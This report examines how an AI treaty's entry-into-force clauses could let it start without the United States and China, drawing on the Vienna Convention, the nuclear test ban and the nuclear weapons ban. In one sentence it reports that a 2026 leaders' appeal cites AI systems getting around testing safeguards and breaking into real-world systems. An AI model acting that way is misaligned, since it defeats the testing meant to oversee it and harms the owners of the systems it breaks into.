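# How an AI treaty could enter into force without the United States and China and let them join later

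## How a treaty becomes binding, and where the United States and China stand

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Most of its articles deal with its subject, such as fishing quotas or nuclear tests. The closing articles, called the final clauses, set out who may sign, when the treaty becomes law, whether a state can join while refusing part of the text, and how states can join later or leave. These articles attract little attention unless one or two important states do not want the treaty.

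An AI treaty would face that problem immediately, because the United States and China lead in AI and neither has signed up to the international oversight that a group of other governments began asking for in September 2026. Those governments could still write a treaty. Its final clauses would mostly determine whether it ever bound anyone and on what terms the two countries could join later.

### From adopted text to binding law

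The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties, and its own history illustrates them fairly well. A United Nations conference in Vienna adopted the text on 22 May 1969, by 79 votes to 1 with 19 abstentions. Adoption settles a treaty's wording but does not commit any state to follow it, and a state that voted in favor need not do anything further.

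Signing began the next day, and the United States signed in April 1970. Signing a treaty of this kind means that a government likes the text enough to consider joining. A state becomes bound by ratifying the treaty, which it does by depositing a document of formal consent, called an instrument, with whoever keeps the treaty's records (here the UN Secretary-General). A state that never signed can instead deposit an instrument of accession, which has the same legal effect. The Convention's final clauses set its start for the thirtieth day after the thirty-fifth deposit. That deposit came in late December 1979, and the Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980, becoming law for the states that had joined by then.

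Neither the United States nor China was one of them. China acceded in September 1997, more than seventeen years after the Convention entered into force, with a reservation (a declaration that excludes or modifies a provision for the state making it) against the article on compulsory settlement of disputes. The United States Senate has had the Convention since 1971 and has never approved it, though the State Department regards many of its rules as customary law, meaning rules that bind states through settled practice whether or not they have joined a treaty. So a treaty can start without both powers, gain one of them later, and still constrain the other to some extent. The example is a limited guide to an AI treaty, because the Vienna Convention mostly recorded what foreign ministries already did and so required very little of a great power that joined, while a treaty limiting which AI models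 companies may train would require a lot.

Under Article 18, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty goes, but on the usual, narrow reading, a signatory need not comply with the treaty yet and must only avoid making later compliance pointless. Suppose an AI treaty required states to keep the most dangerous models secure. A signatory that went on training such models would probably not breach Article 18, but one that hurried to publish their weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) might well do so, since nobody can recall a published file.

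A state that has signed a treaty can easily end its Article 18 obligations. The United States signed the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, in December 2000 and ended those obligations in May 2002 with a short letter to the Secretary-General. A US or Chinese signature on an AI treaty would therefore be useful, but it would be a weak basis for relying on either country.

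### Who decides when a treaty starts, and for whom

Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force when its text specifies or when the negotiating states agree. If they have settled nothing, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The Convention defines a negotiating state as one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text. An AI treaty that relied on this default would never enter into force if the United States and China took part in drawing up and adopting its text but then declined to ratify it. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, but that is a separate decision. The final clauses apply from adoption, because someone has to count the ratifications before the treaty enters into force.

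Drafters can use three main kinds of entry-into-force clause. A named-state requirement means the treaty takes effect only after every state on a list has ratified it, such as the 44 states listed in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. A count threshold requires a set number of ratifications from any states, which was 50 for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. A weighted threshold also requires the ratifying states to account for a set share of some total. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

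Whichever clause the drafters pick, the treaty will create neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 34). An obligation binds a non-party only if the parties intended it to and the non-party accepts it expressly in writing (Article 35). A right is easier to grant because the non-party's assent is presumed until it indicates otherwise (Article 36). An AI treaty could therefore give the United States and China access to its incident warnings from the first day, but it could not require either of them to report incidents without that state's written acceptance.

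The parties can still make commitments to each other that affect non-parties, such as restricting certain trade with them or regulating foreign AI companies that do business in the parties' territory. These commitments don't violate Article 34 because they bind only the parties, though the governments affected may still object.

When people say that the world "has" a treaty, they often conflate three conditions: negotiators have adopted a text, the treaty is in force and so binds its parties, and the treaty is effective, meaning that it changes the activity it was written to regulate. An entry-into-force clause controls only the second condition, while much of the argument about treaties without great powers is about the third. Fifty states with no large AI developer among them could bring a treaty into force without changing the training of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose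 systems of the day). States also sometimes comply, out of interest or habit, with a treaty that never entered into force.

### What other governments have asked for

Recent diplomacy has produced two political declarations but no treaty on control of frontier models. On 21 September 2026, at United Nations headquarters in New York, the Finnish president Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a one-page appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real-world systems. It calls on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The last request, the one that could lead to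 a treaty, is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is useful for a drafter because the agency's 1956 treaty had an unusual rule for entry into force. It required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The drafters wanted some of the nuclear powers of the day to join before the agency opened, without giving any one of them a veto.

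The Finnish presidency counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The president of the European Commission also signed. At the end of October, The Independent Singapore reported in *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* that nine more countries had followed. If that is right, the total is 29. Several of these are middle powers, states with economic or technical weight in AI. But the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were missing at launch.

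The Call is not legally binding. It creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A leader's name under it is also not a signature under the Vienna Convention, so even the limited duty in Article 18 does not apply. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative and repeated its request for an institution, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). When the leaders met online in late October to discuss next steps, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot programme for sharing reports of AI incidents and near misses. The pilot would be a sensible first step, but it is far from negotiating a treaty.

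France then led a second text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The companies that signed it promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Governments and companies together promise to work on common risk management, accountability and sharing information about major threats. This text is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that such promises had not worked before and would not work without regulators to follow them up.

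Accounts of who signed the Paris text differ. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Global News adds Japan, and Libnanews (2026) counts seven companies. The accounts do not conflict on the United States and China. BetaKit reports that neither government has signed, and that Google and Meta have not either. France is the only government on BetaKit's list that did not back the Call at its launch.

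### What the two powers have agreed with each other

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, the United States and China set up a bilateral channel on AI, which the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general). They also agreed to create a line for communicating about AI incidents. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, objected that nobody had said which incidents would warrant using the line or what either side would owe the other. The line was still not operational in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting carried by VOA (2026).

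The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese readout was vaguer and pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which saw no major breakthrough.

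BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports more, that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. None of the other accounts supports this claim, and a drafter should not rely on it. Even Bessent's version is an oral report of an understanding between two leaders, with no published text, no verification and no role for any third state. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

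### What each power has refused

The United States and China have each signed some earlier declarations on AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, according to Out-Law News's *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The list of signatories to the Seoul statement of May 2024, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, includes the United States but not China. In Paris nine months later, China signed and the United States did not, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025).

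| Declaration | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris AI Action Summit declaration | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris call for AI safety and security | November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

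The United States now refuses on principle. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the country opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His government does accept commitments with states it chooses. Days before the summit, it announced the San Francisco Declaration, a text on securing AI supply chains that it signed with nine partners. Three of them (Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had also signed the Call. An earlier administration went further and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024.

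China has not rejected international rules in that way. Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and Beijing leads its own treaty body, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Its stated objection is to exclusive membership. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reported. That objection does not explain why China has not endorsed the Call, which is still open to any country's leader. The Tribune's writer suspects that Beijing enjoys the moral high ground on governance without accepting any limits on its AI capabilities. This may be right, but nobody has yet tested it by offering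 China a treaty text with real limits.

The obstacles to Chinese and American membership differ. China might conceivably join a treaty it had helped write in a forum it considers open, but it would probably look hard at who wrote any rules made before it joined. The United States, for now, objects to having global rules at all, and better drafting is unlikely to change that. But Trump has two years left in office, and the Vienna Convention took more than ten years to go from adoption to entry into force, so a different administration may well decide whether the United States joins an AI treaty.

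## Requiring named states to ratify: the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. By late August 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). Thirty years after its adoption, it is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The United States and China are two of the nine, which makes the treaty the closest precedent for an AI treaty that requires both to ratify.

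### How Article XIV works

Article XIV requires all 44 states listed in Annex 2 to ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. According to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of them deposits its ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

According to the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's start, the negotiators listed states that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors by 1996. Having a reactor was a very rough sign that a country could one day build a bomb, and it put Bangladesh, Chile and Switzerland on the list. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, examined the clause for a Vienna research centre in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019). He counts 35 of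 the 44 listed states as having already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These states could not lawfully test anyway, so their ratifications added little, yet any of them could have held up the whole treaty.

Ratifications by states not on the list do not affect when the treaty enters into force. When Tonga ratified in the summer of 2026, the number of required ratifications still missing stayed at nine. Even if only one were missing, the treaty would still bind nobody. The ratifying states cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure (Article VII) to shorten the list, because that procedure has no legal effect until the treaty is in force.

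### How the negotiators arrived at the list

The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. A simple count of ratifications was available as a model, but Carlson says key states rejected it. They wanted the treaty to enter into force only after every state able to test had ratified it: the five nuclear-weapon states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and three "threshold" states (India, Israel and Pakistan). Histories usually name Britain, China and Russia as pressing hardest for this, and Pakistan did not want to be bound without India.

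The United States proposed requiring every state with nuclear reactors to ratify the treaty before it entered into force, with a provision for waiving missing ratifications. Once all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified, a majority of the ratifying states could call a conference to decide whether to grant the waiver. Britain did not support this provision, and the final text kept the ratification requirement without it. Carlson regrets the omission, but the waiver would not have brought the treaty into force, because the United States and China have never ratified.

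India wanted the nuclear-weapon states to promise to eliminate their arsenals by a fixed date, and they would not. Its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, said in June 1996 that the treaty seemed "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). By India's own account, it announced that it would not subscribe to the draft, and withdrew its stations from the planned monitoring network on 26 June, before the new entry-into-force clause, which gave it a veto, appeared on 28 June.

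India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, called the clause unprecedented and said that it contained "an element of implied coercion", according to a United Nations (1996) press release of 30 August. The complaint was legally weak, since naming India in a treaty it had not joined put no duty on it, but it was stronger politically because every supporter of the test ban could now blame India for the delay. Shah was also right to say that the negotiators had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto". India had proposed copying the clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required 65 ratifications from any states. The test ban passed 65 ratifications within about five years, though this comparison slightly favours India's proposal because governments ratified the test ban knowing that it would not bind them yet.

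Xanthe Hall writes in IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) that the negotiations ended on 9 August without unanimity. India blocked both the text and its transmittal to the UN General Assembly. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Australia submitted the same text directly to the Assembly, where no single state has a veto, on 22 August. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. This bypassed India's veto over adoption, but India could still block the treaty's entry into force.

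### The nine states still missing

Governments do not always publish a formal reason for staying out of a treaty, so much of the table below comes from a country-by-country survey, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010). The survey is old, but none of the eight states it covers has ratified since.

| State | Status in late 2026 | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
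| United States | Signed 1996 | The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 |
| China | Signed 1996 | Very likely to ratify, but only after the United States |
| Russia | Signed 1996, ratified 2000, withdrew its ratification 2023 | The United States had not ratified |
| India | Not signed | No dated promise of nuclear disarmament, and the entry-into-force clause itself |
| Pakistan | Not signed | Has said it will sign once India does |
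| Israel | Signed 1996 | Links approval to a Middle East peace |
| Egypt | Signed 1996 | Links approval to a Middle East peace |
| Iran | Signed 1996 | Says the treaty falls short on nuclear disarmament |
| North Korea | Not signed | No clear public reason; it tested six times between 2006 and 2017 |

The American refusal matters most because so many of the other holdouts cite it. The Constitution requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate for ratification, but on 13 October 1999 senators voted 51 to 48 against the treaty. Opponents argued that nobody could verify compliance and that the United States could not maintain its arsenal without testing. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never brought the treaty to a vote. The first Trump administration said in 2018 that it would not seek the Senate's approval.

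Early ratifications may not last while a treaty waits to enter into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, after 23 years, citing the United States' failure to ratify, according to GKToday's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an Indian study guide. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia only had to pass a law. If it had been in force, Russia would have had to claim that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme national interests. Russia remains a signatory, but the number of listed states that have ratified fell from 36 to 35.

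In recent talk of resuming tests, each power has again pointed to another. WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that in late 2025 Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret and told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Both countries deny this. Russia's deputy foreign minister said Russia would test only if Washington did so first. The state outlet RT's *Захарова* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the testing moratorium and said Russia still observes its own moratorium.

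The United States has also accused China of conducting a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the available monitoring data are inconclusive and that nobody has independently confirmed the claim. An on-site inspection might have settled the matter, but it would need 30 votes in the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, which cannot exist until the treaty is in force. By not ratifying, the states that complain most about secret tests are therefore blocking the best means of detecting them.

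Kimball says that no state is openly violating the ban and that the world has seen fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. But Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Kommersant that a test by any major nuclear power would very probably lead others to follow (*Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Floyd wants the United States, China and Russia to ratify the test ban together. Even if they did, the treaty would still need six more ratifications, including North Korea's.

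### What the list does to bargaining

Under Article XIV, a listed state can keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it, and it loses little by doing so. The United States has not ratified, but it receives data from the treaty's monitoring network, which already runs provisionally. A listed state that does ratify gets no legal benefit until every other listed state has ratified too. States therefore have a reason to wait for one another. Pakistan is waiting for India, whose prime minister indicated in 2009 that American ratification would prompt India to act, and China is also waiting for the United States. In January 2011 the American and Chinese presidents jointly declared that they supported early entry into force and would work together towards it, but neither country has ratified since.

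A state can stop waiting for others to ratify first. Indonesia, one of the states whose ratification the test ban requires, announced in April 2010 that it would go ahead without waiting for the United States and China, and it ratified in February 2012. But Indonesia had no nuclear weapons and no rival whose tests it feared, so it gave up very little by ratifying.

Article XIV's list of required states allowed nine refusals to keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone else, including the 179 states that had consented to it. It would be unfair to blame the article for the refusals themselves, because the Senate would probably have voted the same way under a clause that needed only 65 ratifications, and China could still have waited for Washington.

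The best argument for the list is that it binds no state while a rival stays free. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, less than two years after the treaty opened for signature. If the treaty had needed only a set number of ratifications and had already entered into force, China might have been legally barred from testing while a neighbour tested. The list also made it safe to ratify early. France and Britain ratified in 1998, knowing that the treaty would not bind them until the other nuclear powers had ratified. A treaty that enters into force without a holdout may also reduce the pressure on that state to join. Carlson treats this as a key question and does not claim to know the answer.

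However, states may not need a list for this protection. A government that fears being bound alone can hold back its ratification until its rival ratifies. If it has already joined, the treaty lets it withdraw when its supreme interests are at stake. The list also gives each listed state the power to stop other states from binding themselves to each other, which most listed states never asked for. A narrower device would be a conditional obligation, which loosens for a party if a specified rival tests. It would protect the worried state and keep the treaty in force for the rest.

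### Why nobody has repaired the clause

The negotiators foresaw some delay. If the treaty was not in force three years after opening for signature, the ratifying states could meet to decide by consensus on measures "to accelerate the ratification process". They have held fourteen of these Article XIV conferences, one every other year from 1999 to 2025. Each has agreed on a final document, and the CTBTO links the conferences to the treaty's near-universal membership. Their effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary diplomacy, and the gains in membership have come almost entirely from states whose ratification is not required for entry into force.

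| Date | All ratifications | Ratifications from the 44 listed states |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 144 | 35 |
| February 2012 | 157 | 36 |
| March 2019 | 168 | 36 |
| September 2025 | 178 | 35 |
| August 2026 | 179 | 35 |

In more than eighteen years the treaty gained 35 ratifications overall but made no net progress among the listed states, since Indonesia ratified and Russia withdrew its ratification. The CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration* (2025) regrets "the absence for many years of any further progress" among those states. It offers fifteen measures, such as regional seminars, a contact list of volunteer countries and legal help with ratification. These may well bring in a few more small states, but none addresses the reasons that the nine listed states still outside the treaty give for not ratifying.

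Carlson goes through four stronger remedies, each of which would give the whole treaty legal force without the missing states.

Supporters could write a new treaty that copies the test ban but has an easier entry-into-force clause. Or they could write a shorter agreement that declares the existing treaty in force among its parties. Copying the text risks reopening arguments that the negotiators settled in 1996, and either option might require governments to seek approval from their parliaments a second time.

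The test ban treaty's amendment procedure cannot be used until the treaty enters into force. States once got round a similar obstacle by making a separate agreement that substantially changed the seabed-mining part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea before that convention entered into force. This is a useful precedent, but it worked because governments were willing to make a new agreement, and the test ban's supporters have not shown that they are willing to make one.

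The ratifying states could waive Annex 2 by declaring, in a protocol or resolution, that they no longer insist on ratification by all 44 states it lists. Carlson thinks this could work legally if they all set up the treaty's institutions and act as though it is in force, because "the law will follow the facts". Every ratifying state would have to agree, since each consented to be bound only once all 44 had ratified, and the others cannot compel it to accept fewer.

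Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, the negotiating states could agree to apply the test ban treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally for 47 years. Applying the whole test ban treaty this way would add the legal prohibition, the decision-making bodies and on-site inspections. Carlson suggests that the General Assembly authorise this by resolution, since it adopted the treaty's text. Some states have already said they disagree with the idea.

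Carlson holds that all four shortcuts would need consensus among the ratifying states, because otherwise the treaty would split into one regime for states that accepted the shortcut and another for those that did not. He also thinks the ratifying states are highly unlikely to go ahead without the United States, given its importance to the treaty's purpose and to the monitoring budget. In 2019 he concluded that none of the four was realistic. The prospects have since worsened, because a waiver would now have to excuse three of the five nuclear-weapon states rather than two.

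He also made a more modest proposal, that willing states provisionally apply only Article I, the ban itself. This would avoid the cost and the institutions, and he thought supporters could launch it within six months. But if few states took part, commitment to the treaty would look weak. The fifteen measures in the 2025 draft declaration do not include this proposal.

### Naming the United States and China in an AI treaty

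An AI treaty could name far fewer states than 44. If it named only the United States and China, two ratifications would satisfy the requirement, and states such as Bangladesh or Chile could not block it. But these are the two ratifications its sponsors are least likely to get. The current American government rejects global rules on AI and could block the treaty without sending anyone to the negotiations. China could publicly support the treaty, and even sign it, without having to accept any limits while the United States stayed out. The test ban has gone roughly this way, and there is no particular reason to expect an AI treaty to do better.

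The argument that a state should not be bound before its rivals is also weaker for an AI treaty. It mattered to Britain and China in 1996 because they had weapons programmes to restrain. Most of the governments behind the September 2026 call for control of frontier models have no leading AI developer, so Norway or Kenya would lose little by being bound before the United States. A country trying to build up its own AI companies, such as France, might reasonably disagree, and its negotiators may ask the treaty to name states that must ratify before it enters into force.

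Delay would also do more harm to an AI treaty than it has done to the test ban, whose main purpose has largely been met without entry into force. Russia, Britain and the United States stopped testing between 1990 and 1992, before the treaty existed, and China and France stopped in 1996. No comparable pause covers the training of frontier models. If an AI treaty had to wait even five years for every listed country to ratify, it would probably be out of date. The list might be too, since it would reflect which countries led in AI when the treaty was signed.

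If negotiators still want to name the two powers, they should include a clause for waiving the requirement before the treaty is adopted, because the test ban's supporters have found nothing that works afterwards. The clause could let a majority of ratifying states waive a missing named ratification after, say, two years. It should not copy the American proposal of 1996, which allowed a waiver only once all the great powers had joined. Requiring ratification by either the United States or China, rather than both, would prevent either country from blocking the treaty alone, but the treaty would still not enter into force if both refused, as they probably would today.

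## Requiring only a number of ratifications: the nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has been in force since January 2021, although none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. The test ban is still not in force with 179 ratifications, while the nuclear weapons ban needed only 50, from any states. Anyone who wants an AI treaty to start without the United States and China will be tempted to copy that rule, so it matters what the nuclear weapons ban has achieved since 2021.

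### How Article 15 works

Under Article 15, the treaty enters into force 90 days after the fiftieth state deposits its instrument of ratification or accession (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). A state that joins later becomes bound 90 days after its own deposit. Benin, for instance, ratified in December 2020 and was bound from March 2021.

Governments negotiated the treaty in two sessions between March and July 2017, without any of the nine nuclear-armed states. They adopted it on 7 July by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to UNODA's *Treaty overview*. It opened for signature on 20 September 2017. Honduras deposited the fiftieth ratification on 24 October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

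When a treaty requires only a number of ratifications, small states can supply many of them. According to the register of deposits for the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, twenty of the first fifty states to join had fewer than a million inhabitants, and four (the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue) were not UN members. Each deposit counted equally, whether it came from Tuvalu or Nigeria. Twelve of the fifty were made on three September days, during ceremonies in New York, which suggests that a well-timed event can lead governments to act sooner.

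By the end of November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories that had not ratified, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Ratification has slowed, with the first fifty taking about three years and the next twenty-five taking six.

### What entry into force delivered

The treaty became binding on its first fifty parties on 22 January 2021. Each had 30 days to declare whether it had ever owned nuclear weapons and whether any other country kept them on its territory. Each must also enforce the prohibitions with measures such as criminal penalties. Nearly all of them had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons, so the main new prohibitions for them were on hosting another country's weapons and helping anyone else's nuclear programme. Parties must also assist people in their own populations harmed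 by nuclear use or testing, and clean up contaminated land.

Article 7 makes any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the parties it harmed, but this duty currently applies to no one, because no current party is known to have done either.

The parties must meet every two years unless they agree otherwise. They have met three times, in 2022, 2023 and 2025. They have adopted an action plan, set up a scientific advisory group of up to 15 members and begun consultations on states' security concerns. The United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists only 55 of the 73 parties as attending the March 2025 meeting, along with 31 observer states.

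The budget is small and covers little more than these meetings. Under Article 9, parties share the costs on an adjusted version of the scale that sets UN dues, and non-parties that attend as observers also pay a share. For the 2025 meeting, the parties capped any one state's share at 22 per cent. A separate voluntary fund paid for 24 delegates to attend the previous meeting. The treaty has no secretariat of its own and relies on the UN's disarmament office. These arrangements are enough for a treaty whose parties have no warheads to dismantle, but an AI treaty that provided for testing models or inspecting data centres would need a larger budget from its first year.

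### What the first Review Conference decided

The treaty's first Review Conference was held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its declaration calls on every state outside the treaty to join and challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026).

The main practical decision was a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of money and help, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The parties put off creating a trust fund for victims and clean-up. Jiji's Japanese report adds that they agreed instead to set up a special committee on the fund, and will next meet in November 2028 with Indonesia presiding.

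The parties have been discussing this fund since 2022. In 2023 they hoped to establish it in 2025, but in 2025 they passed the work on to the Review Conference. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund* (Atwood and Delaflora Cassol, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, had set out a gradual route in which the parties first gathered data on needs and resources and then agreed on a fund at their next meeting. The conference has done something close to that. Before it met, the British think tank BASIC warned in *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) that too much attention to procedure could delay meaningful help for victims. Another two years of committee work tends to support that warning. A fund is also much harder to fill because the states that carried out the tests, including several of the richest in the world, are all outside the treaty.

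The declaration also calls on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warns about AI in nuclear command systems. Two weeks earlier in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi had reportedly reached a similar understanding without joining any treaty or declaration.

### What the absent states have done since 2017

The nine nuclear-armed states have more usable warheads than they did when governments adopted the ban in 2017. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), a yearly survey that uses the treaty as its standard, estimates that 9,745 warheads were available for military use at the start of 2026. That is 473, or about 5 per cent, more than the low of 9,272 in 2017, and the number has risen every year since then. The total including retired warheads fell slightly in 2025, to 12,187, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some old ones.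 China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals that year, and France announced in March 2026 that it would expand its own.

Any restraint the ban has exerted has been too weak to appear in the figures, but this is not evidence that the ban made matters worse. The survey attributes the deterioration to relations between the major powers, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 for reasons unconnected with the ban.

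The allies of the nuclear-armed states were a more promising target, since many are democracies with active disarmament movements. Norwegian People's Aid counts 33 "umbrella" states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's, and none has joined the ban. In 2025 seven states had policies on hosting foreign nuclear weapons that would breach the ban: Belarus, Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. Many umbrella states have become more involved with their allies' nuclear weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for instance by taking part in exercises for nuclear strikes.

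NATO members have also stopped attending the treaty's meetings. Four of them (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway) came to the first meeting as observers in 2022. Three came in 2023, and none in March 2025 or at the Review Conference. Observing requires very little of a government, so their unwillingness to do even that is a bad sign for the supporters' hopes.

Supporters have slightly stronger evidence that the treaty has affected investment. Its text does not mention finance, although Cuba declared on ratifying that it reads the ban on assistance as covering finance. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the main group behind the treaty, and the Dutch peace organisation PAX count the banks, funds and insurers that finance 24 companies making nuclear weapons. The number fell from 287 in their 2024 report to 260 in the next. Over the same period, the value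 of the shares and bonds these institutions held rose from about $477 billion to about $514 billion. Some investors may well have left because of the treaty, but there is no clear sign that the companies are short of money.

### Whether a low threshold gives an empty treaty

Critics say that a treaty like this binds only countries with nothing to give up. On the day it was adopted, Britain, France and the United States said the ban would not lead to the elimination of a single nuclear weapon, and so far they have been right. Norwegian People's Aid identified 43 states whose conduct in 2025 conflicted with the treaty's prohibitions, and none was a party to it. South Africa and Kazakhstan, the two parties best known for having given up nuclear weapons, did so in the 1990s, before the treaty existed.

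Opponents also say the ban is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. This claim is harder to assess. The last three review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all ended without an agreed outcome, but the first of them, in 2015, came before the ban existed.

Supporters reply that the treaty works by changing what governments and publics regard as acceptable, which takes time. They argue that each new member adds to the political pressure on countries that haven't joined. ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, told reporters at the Review Conference that the treaty had already affected the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had expanded compensation for victims of its own. The timing suggests a link, but people harmed by the tests had campaigned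 in both countries for decades, and neither step affects the countries' nuclear arsenals.

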